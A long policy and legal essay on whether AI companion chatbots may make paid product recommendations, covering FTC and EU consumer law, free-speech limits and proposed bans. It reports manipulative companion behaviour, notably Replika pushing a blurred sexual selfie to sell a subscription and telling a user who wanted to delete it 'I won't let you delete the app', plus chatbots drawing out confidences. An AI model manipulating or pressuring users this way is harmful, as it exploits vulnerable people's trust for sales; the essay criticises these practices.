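People often turn to a companion when they are upset and tell it why, whereas a shop assistant mostly meets people who have decided to go shopping. Figueroa imagines a user who mentions stress and receives a prompt for a mindfulness app. A griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, might nudge a mourner towards products that evoke that person. A user who confesses to low self-esteem might get sympathy and then, in the same tone, a recommendation for a beauty product.

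Advertisers have long tried to guess people's troubles from what they search for and click on. Figueroa points out that a companion has little left to guess, because the user has typed it all out. A companion can also draw out more than the user meant to say. Boine's doctoral thesis in law, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), describes "disclosure ratcheting", in which a chatbot appears to confide something intimate about itself so that the user will do the same.

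The people who use companions most may have the most to confide. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, cites a Harvard Business School case study on Replika. The company's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job.

A researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans had similar worries about ChatGPT, where people discuss their medical fears and religious beliefs. AdExchanger quotes her warning that these conversations could let advertisers manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

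Recommending a product at a well-chosen moment isn't always sinister, but payment narrows the range of suggestions. A mindfulness app is most useful to someone who is stressed, and a friend might well suggest one then. A walk or a call to his sister might help a stressed man just as much, but no advertiser is likely to pay a companion to suggest either.

The record of these moments can also pass to a company that doesn't share the operator's good intentions. In November 2026 Character.AI's stored chats were up for sale. The Consumer Federation of America warned a judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit them (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). A buyer may not keep the promises that users relied on when they confided in a companion unless a court or a law requires it to.

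### No advertisement to ignore

People are practiced at ignoring advertisements. They leave the room during commercials or scroll past banners, which works because the advertisement is separate from what they came for. When a companion is paid to recommend something, the sales pitch is part of the advice, so users can't ignore one without ignoring the other. They could distrust everything the companion says about products, but then they would also lose its good unpaid suggestions.

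EPIC and its co-signers argue that when children use a chatbot, no "formal shift or separate speaker" distinguishes a sponsored answer from a factual one. A label could restore some of that separation, although labels failed to protect users in at least one experiment.

Boine encountered this kind of selling when she tried Replika with the relationship set to friendship. Three minutes after she downloaded the app, and 16 messages into their conversation, the companion wrote, "I miss you… Can I send you a selfie of me right now?" It then sent a blurred, sexually graphic picture of itself, and the app invited her to pay for a subscription to see it clearly. Boine later learned that Replika usually asks whether the user wants a "spicy" selfie or a regular one, but it hadn't asked her. She suspects the aim was to arouse users by surprise so that they would subscribe.

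The subscription offer came from a chatbot that acted like a new friend and claimed to miss Boine after three minutes, which made it harder to dismiss than a banner offering 20% off. In three separate conversations, Boine told Replika she was thinking of deleting the app, and it responded with what she calls threats and emotional blackmail. In one of them it told her, "I won't let you delete the app."

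This was one person's experience, which she first published in 2023, and the app may behave differently now. The episode shows that a companion app can use its persona to sell within minutes. But sixteen messages are too few to form a relationship, so we can't tell whether months of attachment would have made Boine more likely to pay. Replika was also selling its own subscription, so no outside seller paid for the pitch.

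### Senator Markey's letters

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised many of these worries when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI on 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its advertising plans. He asked them to answer by 12 February (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

In the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, Markey (2026) warned that companies could make a promotion look like a friend's personal recommendation, or suggest products when users were most vulnerable. He added that a seller could pay a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content. He asked all seven companies whether they had made or planned any advertising deal that would influence a chatbot's training or recommendations.

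Markey pressed OpenAI on whether it would use what someone wrote during a crisis to choose the advertisements they saw the following week. The company had said it would not show advertisements near conversations about mental health, but it had not addressed this later use.

None of the seven companies appears to have published a formal reply. In a statement carried by The Verge Today, an OpenAI spokesperson said that advertising would help keep the technology "freely accessible to everyday people" and that the company's principles would protect trust. Neither claim answers any of Markey's specific questions.

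Some answers have come out in other ways. Anthropic's promise in February to keep advertising out of Claude covers much of what Markey asked that company. According to Goutbeek, OpenAI's chief executive has said the company will not put advertisements inside ChatGPT's responses. The question about training deserved a formal answer from every company, because outsiders have almost no way to detect such a deal. A written denial to a senator would at least have given regulators a statement to hold the company to.

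### Objections

The most obvious objection to a ban is that adults can choose for themselves. Supporters reply that people can't agree to a deal they don't know about. That is a good answer for hidden payments, but not for a companion that tells users it is sponsored.

Supporters of a bar argue that knowing a companion is a program may not weaken a user's attachment to it. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, an early chatbot. His secretary knew it was only a program, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Tech Policy Press argues that telling today's users they are talking to a machine won't be enough to protect them. Boine adds that the legal line between vulnerable people and average consumers is becoming harder to draw, because dependence on a companion may itself be a vulnerability.

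All this is plausible for some users, but many others presumably treat companions as entertainment. A ban would apply equally to a man who jokes with a pirate character and a widow who talks to a chatbot modeled on her husband.

An adult might also prefer a free, sponsored companion to a paid one. AI girlfriend services cost from $5 to $44 a month, according to the Institute of Network Cultures (2026). Goutbeek replies that if AI therapy tools work, they should go through medical approval and reach patients through the health system, and that if they don't work, people lose little without free access. This reply doesn't cover people who enjoy a companion without needing it to treat anything. However, the objection about price applies mainly to Goutbeek's wider ban, because a law that banned only paid recommendations would still let operators fund a free service with separate advertisements.

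Critics can also say that the harm is still largely a prediction. Figueroa calls his work "anticipatory critique". He concedes that any single purchase may look trivial and argues that the losses are large in aggregate, but he does not estimate them. Goutbeek cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, but acknowledges that studies have so far found relatively little effect on real elections. Companions' recommendations could likewise have little effect on what people actually buy.

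Supporters think waiting would be riskier than acting now. Goutbeek argued in April 2026 that lawmakers should ban paid influence in answers while no company depended on it for revenue. In Goutbeek's view, voluntary promises tend not to last, as with Facebook's early promises to give users control over their data.

The wider ban is already harder to pass, because OpenAI now earns a lot from advertising in ChatGPT and would presumably fight to keep it. The narrower ban would still cost OpenAI little, because all its advertisements so far appear outside ChatGPT's answers. xAI might object, given Elon Musk's plan to let advertisers pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Even so, the narrower ban is unlikely to become easier to pass.

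Selling by AI companions has fewer social checks than selling between friends. Hardly anyone wants to ban Tupperware parties, where the host earns rewards when neighbours place orders, or to stop hairdressers from recommending shampoo they sell. Guests at a Tupperware party know they have come to a sale, and the host will have to face them the next week if the products are faulty. A companion is under no such social pressure, and its operator can put the same sales pitch into millions of conversations in an afternoon.

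The law is stricter about closer relationships. Replika's chief executive once compared companions to therapists, saying that people fall in love with their therapists and that this can't be prevented. Boine answers that therapists are not supposed to encourage those feelings or send their patients sexual material. American therapists also have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first. A therapist who secretly took money from a supplement company to recommend its pills would face serious consequences.

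A companion's role falls somewhere between a hairdresser's and a therapist's, depending on the user. An operator can't know in advance which users will start to confide in a companion, so it makes sense to write the rule for those who do. Users who don't, like the man with the pirate companion, would hardly miss the paid recommendations.

Supporters still have to explain why a companion may sell a subscription but not a tea. Figueroa doesn't really defend the difference. He treats Boine's blurred selfie as an example of commerce intruding on a relationship and counts the virtual gifts that sexual chatbots solicit as an economic harm. A consistent rule would let the operator show its prices on a sign-up page but stop the persona from asking for money.

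Goutbeek defends subscriptions on the grounds that every message uses computing power the operator must pay for, so the operator's ideal subscriber gets what he needs from a few messages. Advertising, by contrast, rewards operators for keeping people talking. This argument is more convincing for spreadsheet help than for companions, whose subscribers may keep paying because they are attached. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users who had grown fond of the model protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days, though, as Claypool notes, for paying users.

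A ban only on payments from outside sellers would leave operators with this reason to deepen users' attachment. It would also leave the blurred selfie to general consumer law, though Boine believes European law already treats it as an unfair commercial practice.

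## The case for allowing recommendations under labels and existing law

Opponents of a ban would regulate a paid tea recommendation under general consumer law, with a label telling the user about the payment. They argue that people want product advice and that advertising pays for chatbots many users couldn't otherwise afford.

Two of the main defenders of chatbot advertising want advertisements kept separate from the chatbot's answers, and don't defend paid recommendations. OpenAI promises answers driven by what is "objectively useful, never by advertising". Snyder, writing for the Network Advertising Initiative, argues that commercial content should not influence, or appear to influence, a chatbot's core responses. The case for letting a companion make paid recommendations itself, under a label, therefore relies more on think tanks that distrust regulation and on general arguments about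 adult choice.

### Advice people ask for

People already ask chatbots for help with buying decisions. OpenAI says, for example, that ChatGPT can help someone choosing business software or planning a renovation to set criteria and compare alternatives. The man who sleeps badly might ask his companion which white-noise machine to buy. A good answer would save him an evening of reading reviews, and a companion that remembers his thin walls and small budget could give a better one than most shop assistants.

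Figueroa's ban would leave unpaid advice like this alone, so its opponents have to show that payment adds something useful.

Paid recommendations might sometimes help users. A seller could pay to have a companion mention a product too new to appear in the model's training data, and OpenAI argues that advertising helps small and emerging brands compete. Commissions also fund some good advice. Wirecutter, the product-review site owned by The New York Times, tests products and earns money when readers buy through its links. A ban on all commissions would rule out a companion funded the same way.

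But a seller can give an operator facts about a new product without paying for favourable treatment, and if sellers bid for mentions, large brands may outbid small ones. Wirecutter's readers also rely on its editors to choose products separately from the staff who negotiate commissions. A companion would need a similar separation, and its users could not easily check that it existed.

### Paying for free access

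OpenAI's main public argument for advertising is that it lets more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. The company earns money from the advertisements, but the argument could still be right.

Ambrose (2026) makes a similar case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Ambrose opposes a ban on targeted advertising, arguing that the lost revenue would leave fewer free or cheap services for children and that poorer households would suffer most. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan. It usually favours light regulation of technology and receives some of its funding from large technology companies.

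At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising revenue came to roughly $1 a year for each of its more than a billion weekly users, compared with $96 for a year of the Go plan. Revenue per user was higher among people who saw advertisements, and advertising revenue was growing fast. Even so, advertising can't have covered much of the cost of serving free users by then, and OpenAI had described its subscription and business sales as "already strong" in January. A small companion app with few subscribers and no business customers may need advertising much more than OpenAI does.

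A ban only on paid recommendations would still let companion apps earn money from separate advertisements. But an app might earn more from a pitch in the persona's voice than from an ad below the reply. If so, the extra money would come from the users' trust that supporters of a ban want to protect.

Ambrose adds that critics misunderstand targeted advertising, because services mostly sell access to an audience rather than data about named people. That addresses one worry about privacy but not the worry about persuasion, since a tea company can profit from a tired man's attachment to his AI companion without learning his name.

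### Labels and adult choice

Adults already encounter paid promotion from influencers and in films. Ambrose recommends that the law require chatbots to disclose paid content in their output, as search engines and influencers are expected to do. An adult who knows that a company is paying for a recommendation can discount it, ignore it, or buy the product anyway. Representative Seth Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would apply this approach to chatbots across the United States, including to affiliate links and sponsor-funded training data.

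One advantage of labels and existing law over a ban is that a man who enjoys a free, sponsored pirate companion could keep it, and nobody else would have to decide whether he was too lonely to receive recommendations for rum.

Snyder's test is whether people who see sponsored content understand that it is sponsored, not just whether it has a label. Snyder thinks labels designed for other media may need to change for chatbots. In May 2026, Snyder found that a Volkswagen advertisement in ChatGPT came with a link explaining how advertising worked, but a Hilton advertisement did not.

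In the same report, Ambrose advises lawmakers against warning labels on chatbots because most users ignore them, and predicts that people will click through them as they do with cookie banners. This is awkward for anyone who relies on labels. Ambrose could fairly reply that those labels warn about general dangers, whereas a sponsorship label gives one fact about one message. But a child who can't understand a warning probably won't understand the word "sponsored" either.

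In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. Users may not mind labelled advertisements, or they may barely notice them. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than OpenAI's summary can.

### The cost of vague rules

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to rules that operators can't interpret. Its *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticises two Washington State bills for using phrases such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" without defining them. It predicts that courts would argue about tone and intent, and that operators would restrict harmless conversations to stay safe.

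The comment doesn't discuss advertising, but the same thing could happen with products. Suppose a law fined operators whenever a companion "exploited emotional trust" to promote something. A cautious operator might stop its companions from naming any brand, and the man who asked about white-noise machines would get only general information about why sleep matters. Ambrose makes a related complaint about definitions, noting that one federal bill meant for AI companions would originally have covered Siri.

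Goutbeek's proposal is open to this objection because operators and regulators could argue for years about whether a chatbot "simulates empathy". The objection applies less to a ban on payment. The Reason Foundation asks lawmakers for objective and testable requirements, and whether a tea company paid an operator is a much more objective question than whether a compliment was excessive. Affiliate deals and partnerships would still produce hard cases.

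### What American law already covers

Opponents of new rules often say that existing law is enough. One way to test this claim is to compare two versions of the companion's paid suggestion of herbal tea to a tired man. In the first, the screen doesn't show that the suggestion is paid. In the second, the words "Paid promotion" appear clearly above the message, and the man reads them.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

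The undisclosed tea recommendation almost certainly fails this test. The man reasonably takes the suggestion as advice, and knowing about the payment would probably change how much weight he gave it. Sayyed (2026), commenting for TechFreedom, a think tank wary of technology regulation, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. Sayyed's examples include DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector. The FTC challenged what those companies had claimed about their AI, so a case about hidden payment for a chatbot's advice would be a new kind, though not a difficult one.

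The labelled recommendation is probably not deceptive, so the FTC would have to argue that it is unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The price of a box of tea is a small loss, although small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. It would be harder to show that the man couldn't reasonably avoid the loss, because he could say no. The FTC would have to persuade a court that his attachment made refusing unreasonably difficult, and it has no obvious precedent for that.

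The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to testimonials and influencers. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a connection to the seller that consumers wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement, the message must disclose it clearly. In 2023, the FTC extended the guides to endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. This seems to include an AI companion that has a name and a face and gives opinions about products.

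Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a companion's recommendation is generally fine if it is labelled and improper if it is not. But an endorser who claims to use a product must actually use it, so a companion that says it drinks a tea every night would break the guides even with a perfect label. The guides fit the operator's own sales less well, since a companion selling its premium plan arguably speaks for the advertiser. They are also only the FTC's interpretation of the law, and to win a case the agency must still prove a breach of Section 5.

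For children, the FTC staff paper *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023) goes further, though it is not binding. It advises companies not to blur advertising with entertainment or educational content. It also recommends spoken and written disclosures at the moment a product appears, but warns that disclosure may not work for younger children. For a nine-year-old user, both tea recommendations would go against this advice, because even the labelled one appears in the middle of an ordinary chat.

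The closest American guidance on companions was *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a June 2024 post on the FTC's business blog by Atleson, an attorney in the agency's advertising division. Atleson told companies to make clear which parts of a chat are paid content. Separately, Atleson said companies shouldn't use people's bonds with a chatbot to get them to pay for more services, or for "steering them to affiliated businesses". Atleson also said a chatbot shouldn't plead with users who try to cancel. Replika pleaded this way when Boine talked of deleting the app.

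Under this advice, the label would solve only part of the problem, because the companion still introduces the tea by saying that it has been worrying about the man, which uses his attachment to sell. In *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, Culp, Harned and Rovai, lawyers at Fenwick, read the advice as a warning against using the familiarity that chatbots create to push sales, though they noted that enforcement had not been extensive.

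The FTC has since withdrawn the post. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts Warning of Threat AI Poses* reports that the agency removed other AI posts from the same period without explanation. The meaning of Section 5 has not changed, but companies no longer have official American guidance that treats selling through attachment as a problem in its own right.

A newer FTC proposal could fill some of the gap, perhaps unintentionally. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' output for "undisclosed ideological objectives". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the theory is that companies market chatbots as giving the best answer they can, so secretly steering them away from that answer deceives users. A company could avoid trouble by disclosing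 its aims to users, but Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* notes that it would have to do so repeatedly and conspicuously.

The theory applies to paid influence at least as well as to ideological influence. A tea company's payment steers the answer, and the user has no reason to expect it. Critics such as Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government would become the judge of what is true. That problem is serious when the subject is politics or religion, but much smaller when the FTC only has to establish whether a seller paid. The proposal would not stop the labelled tea recommendation, though, because its remedy is disclosure.

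### Hidden commercial intent in European law

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 7 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading omissions. A business breaks it by omitting, hiding or unclearly presenting information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Article 7(2) also requires the business to identify the commercial intent of a practice "if not already apparent from the context". In each case the failure must be likely to lead the consumer to a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made. European courts read "decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop, so clicking through to the tea company's website might count.

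The undisclosed recommendation very likely breaks Article 7, because nothing in a conversation about tiredness suggests that a seller is paying for the recommendation, and the companion's apparent concern suggests that no one is. The labelled recommendation complies if the man sees the label in time and understands it.

Other parts of the directive could still apply to the labelled version, which is a difference from American law. Regulators must judge a practice from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group if it is likely to affect only that group's behaviour and the business could foresee this. The directive also bans aggressive practices, including exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A few bad nights probably wouldn't be serious enough, but a bereavement might be, so a griefbot that used a widow's first weeks of mourning to sell her a memorial locket could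 break this rule even with a label. Finally, the directive forbids advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, so even a labelled companion couldn't tell a child to ask Dad for the tea.

Penalties can be heavier in Europe too. When national authorities act together against a widespread breach, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so a hidden deal with a tea company might end in an order to stop. The FTC can seek fines if the company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule, or knowingly does something the agency has already ruled illegal.

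### What regulators have done so far

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies make money from users' engagement. The agency used a power meant for broad studies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* describes it as a way to demand reports and documents without a specific case in mind.

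The FTC does not appear to have published any findings or brought any case from that inquiry. Fifteen months isn't unusually long for such a study. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. But companion companies can change a lot in four years. Character.AI is already bankrupt, and 40 attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

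The FTC has also acted on other AI matters. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) ties the subpoenas to safety incidents, and Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the companion inquiry. States can also enforce their own consumer laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states sued OpenAI that month in separate but coordinated cases, and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

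Existing law probably forbids undisclosed payment for recommendations, but regulators have yet to show that they can detect it. American law also offers little protection against a labelled pitch that works because the user is attached to the companion.

### The free-speech objection

To decide whether a limit on advertising violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, American courts usually apply a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that stopped electric companies from promoting the use of electricity. The test has four steps:

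1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government may ban it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than necessary. Later cases ask for a reasonable fit, so the government needn't choose the mildest measure possible.

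The undisclosed tea recommendation fails the first step of the commercial speech test because hiding the payment misleads the man, so a legislature could ban it without much constitutional risk. The labelled recommendation concerns a lawful product and, if the label works, misleads nobody, so the government would have to justify banning it for adults.

Protecting people from sales pressure that exploits emotional dependence would probably count as a substantial government interest. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of an Ohio lawyer who had pursued an 18-year-old client while she lay in traction. The Court thought in-person pressure from a skilled advocate at a bad moment could prevent a sensible choice. A companion that pitches to someone in distress is at least somewhat similar. But the government can't simply argue that adults make poor decisions when they hear truthful advertising.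 The Court rejected that kind of reasoning in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices.

A ban for adults looks weakest at the third step. In 1993 the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting business clients in person or by phone, because the state had no real evidence of harm. Two years later it upheld, by five votes to four, a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The state's bar association had a two-year study showing that the letters upset people and damaged lawyers' reputation. A legislature that relied on Figueroa's "anticipatory critique" today would be closer to Florida's position in the accountants case. Exempting the operator's own subscriptions could also hurt the law in court, since a large exemption can suggest that a law doesn't serve its purpose.

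At the fourth step, a court would ask why labels weren't enough, since the government can usually require a company to state plain facts about its own advertising. The answer depends on whether labels work, especially for people who are attached to the companion. Without good evidence that labels fail, a court would probably strike down a ban on labelled recommendations to adults. In 2011 the Supreme Court also suggested that some laws aimed at particular marketers face an even stricter test.

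The first step is easier for the government if the ban covers only minors, because a six-year-old may not understand a label that an adult would. If the child can't tell that the companion is selling, a court could treat the pitch as misleading despite the label. This argument is much weaker for a sixteen-year-old, who has probably seen thousands of sponsored posts.

Courts readily accept that protecting children is a substantial interest, and decades of research on television advertising would help justify a ban for younger children. A ban for teenagers would again be harder to justify. Most of that research concerns whether children recognise advertising, and supporters would need to show that a trusted companion influences teenagers even when they recognise its recommendations as advertising.

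The fit depends on how the law affects adults. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, partly because it covered so much of some cities that adults lost access to lawful advertising. A chatbot operator, by contrast, can treat each account differently, and OpenAI already withholds advertisements from users it predicts are under 18. A ban limited to accounts that the operator knows or predicts belong to minors would hardly affect adults. A law that made everyone prove their age would raise further objections, including Ambrose's about privacy, although in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that required age checks on pornographic websites.

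A ban on paid recommendations to young children would therefore probably survive. A ban covering all minors has a reasonable chance of surviving, and a better chance if evidence about teenagers supports it.

Television was easier to regulate because broadcasters use a limited public resource and need a government licence. In 1969 the Supreme Court relied on the shortage of frequencies to let the FCC place duties on broadcasters that it could not have placed on newspapers. In 1978 the Court added that broadcasts reach into the home and are unusually accessible to children. In 1997 it refused to extend this reasoning to the internet, and chatbot operators need no federal licence to talk to the public.

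The difference may matter less for advertising than for other speech. The FCC defended its rule on web addresses under the ordinary test for commercial speech, and Congress applied the limits on advertising time to cable as well, which doesn't rely on scarce frequencies. However, the host-selling policy seems never to have faced a serious free-speech challenge in court. The 1977 appeal came from campaigners who thought the FCC had done too little. Broadcasters depended on the agency for their licences, so they had good reason not to challenge it over a rule about cartoon characters. The policy's survival is therefore weak evidence of how a similar rule for chatbots would fare.

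**Whether a chatbot's output is speech.** Some regulators might hope to avoid the First Amendment by arguing that a chatbot's output isn't speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a Florida teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, as Figueroa notes, so the court never gave a final answer.

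Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) takes the opposite view. It relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full First Amendment protection, and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about what to show as editorial judgement. On this view, the steering the FTC wants to police is editing. But a companion generates each reply during the conversation, whereas people write a game's script in advance. The Court in *Moody* also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

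The dispute matters less for paid recommendations than for chatbots' other output. When a tea company pays for a message and an operator arranges for the companion to deliver it, people have chosen what to communicate. That makes the pitch easier to recognise as speech than the companion's small talk is, but also easier to recognise as advertising, so *Central Hudson* applies.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it would restrict only payments, so a companion could still praise a product if nobody paid for the praise. American law already has similar rules for advice that people depend on. It is a crime to pay a doctor to recommend treatment that Medicare will cover, and companies involved in closing a house sale may not pay kickbacks to an estate agent who refers buyers to them. Telling the patient or buyer about the payment generally doesn't make it legal.

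This is probably the best answer to the free-speech objection, but courts may not accept it for companions. Advertising involves paying someone to deliver a message, so a judge could see a ban on the payment as a ban on the advertisement. The kickback laws also rest on evidence of specific harms, such as unnecessary treatment and inflated fees. Legislators who want to model a ban on these laws would have to show that paid recommendations do comparable harm to users who trust their companions.

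## The case for a partial ban, and the laws that already contain one

A partial ban would stop chatbots from selling to the people least able to resist a pitch, and would only require labels when they sell to other adults. Supporters usually want to protect children first, then people in distress and people who use a chatbot as a therapist. Most American chatbot laws and bills that restrict selling are partial bans, though several restrict very little.

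### Whom a partial ban would protect

The case for a ban is strongest where labels do little to protect users. A seven-year-old may read the word "sponsored" without understanding that a company paid for the sentence below it.

The argument for protecting teenagers has to be different, because a sixteen-year-old knows what an advertisement is. Supporters point to how readily teenagers confide in chatbots. Senator Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, states in its findings that a third of teenagers have chosen to talk to an AI companion instead of a person about something serious. The television rules are no precedent here, because they cover only programmes for children aged 12 and under.

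The FTC's Funeral Rule is a precedent outside television for protecting people in distress. Since 1984 it has required funeral homes to give itemised prices and barred certain sales tactics, because someone arranging a parent's funeral is too distressed to compare prices. The same person gets no such help when buying a car. A partial ban could also depend on the user's situation. A companion could show the man who sleeps badly a labelled, paid suggestion for headphones on an ordinary evening, but not on the night his wife leaves him.

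A funeral director knows that the customer is bereaved, whereas a companion's operator would have to infer it from the conversation. Software that reliably detects distress would also be very useful to an unscrupulous advertiser. But several states already require companions to detect talk of suicide, and an operator could use the same detector to turn off product recommendations. This would catch the most serious cases but miss most of the others, such as a user who says only that he isn't sleeping.

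Therapy-like services are easier to identify because operators usually advertise them as such. People use them to get help with a problem and may expect the loyalty that human therapists owe their patients.

A partial ban would also cost large operators little. OpenAI already doesn't show ads to users it predicts are under 18 or in conversations about mental health, so a law would mostly make its promises binding. A companion app with many teenage users and few subscribers would lose more revenue. A ban limited to minors is also more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that covers adults.

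### Lonely adults

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells her AI companion that she hates her skin, and a face-cream company offers the operator money to recommend its cream. A ban based on age would make the operator wait until she turns 18. By then she will have confided in the companion for three years, and it can start selling to her as long as it labels the recommendations.

The FCC restricted host-selling partly because advertisers could exploit a trusted relationship, and that reason applies to adults too. Adults also have more money to lose. Over 35 million American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, which is more than the country's entire population aged 13 to 17, about 21 million.

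Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) states that companions' emotionally adaptive conversations "may influence user beliefs, feelings, and behaviors", whatever the user's age, yet its rules against emotional manipulation protect only minors. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that a group of civil rights organisations complained that a package of children's bills in Congress, including Markey's, set no enforceable federal AI rules for all ages. Their complaint was about transparency, discrimination and personal data, but it applies equally well to companions recommending products.

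Defenders of a partial ban can answer that lonely adults are still capable of making their own decisions, including signing leases and getting married. Few people would want an operator to assess whether they are too lonely to receive product recommendations. Without such an assessment, the only way to protect every lonely adult is to ban recommendations to all adults, as the full ban would.

That answer is fair, but it assumes a partial ban has to be based on age. A legislature could instead bar paid recommendations in products sold as companions, for users of any age, and require general assistants only to label them. Such a rule would cover a widow who talks to a chatbot modelled on her husband, without making her prove her age. It would not cover people who confide in ChatGPT, and JCOTS found that the distinction between the two kinds of product is hard to maintain.

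### Checking everyone's age

An operator can't treat minors differently until it knows who they are, and finding out may mean checking adults as well.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how age checks will work under SB 1119, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026. Operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a minor. For apps, the phone's operating system will pass on an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), based on the age it collected at account set-up. Where this doesn't establish a user's age, as on a website, operators must use another method, and the user's own word won't be enough. The state's proposed standards would accept facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor.

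A man who wants to tell a companion that he is lonely may therefore have to show his face or driving licence first. That reduces his privacy, especially if the operator stores the proof of age with his chats. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a related complaint that the Kids Online Safety Act, another bill in the Senate package, would create new privacy risks for users.

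If a ban covers only advertising, though, mistaking a woman of 30 for a minor does little harm, because she only sees fewer advertisements. So an operator could rely on a rough prediction, as OpenAI does, and treat doubtful cases as minors without asking anyone for identification. Someone would have to check the predictions, because an operator earns money each time it mistakes a minor for an adult. Mistakes do users more harm under a law that also denies minors the companion itself, as New York's does.

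### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey's bill, S. 4199, has the strictest rule on selling of any American text. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* records a voice vote and four amendments to the version Markey brought.

In that version, the bill applies to any chatbot that simulates interpersonal interaction, so it covers ChatGPT as well as companions. It binds deployers, who make a chatbot available, and developers, who build the underlying system. If either knows a user is a minor, it may not configure or modify the chatbot to advertise to that user. It also may not have the chatbot recommend a product if the recommendation's "weight or credibility" is "materially affected by a financial connection" with the seller.

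The financial-connection clause takes its language from the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which require disclosure of a connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement". Markey's bill would prohibit such endorsements instead of requiring disclosure, so the face-cream recommendation would be illegal even if labeled.

The change from "might affect" to "is affected" leaves two ways to read the clause. A court could keep the guides' meaning and ask whether the girl would trust the recommendation less if she knew about the money, or it could ask whether the money changed what the chatbot recommended. Suppose the operator earns a 5% commission on whichever cream she buys, and the chatbot ignores commissions when it chooses. The first reading probably forbids this, because she would want to know that the operator profits whenever she buys anything, but it is legal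 on the second.

The first reading would be much easier to enforce, since an investigator could work mainly from the contract. Under the second, the investigator would have to show what the chatbot would have said without the deal. The committee could resolve the ambiguity by restoring the word "might".

The clause gives clearer answers in other cases:

- The companion suggests a cream because its training material praises it, and nobody has paid. This is legal.
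- The cream company pays a website for a flattering article, and the chatbot repeats it. This is probably legal, because no money connects the seller with the operator or developer.
- The operator owns shares in the cream company. This counts as a financial connection, even without any payment for recommendations.
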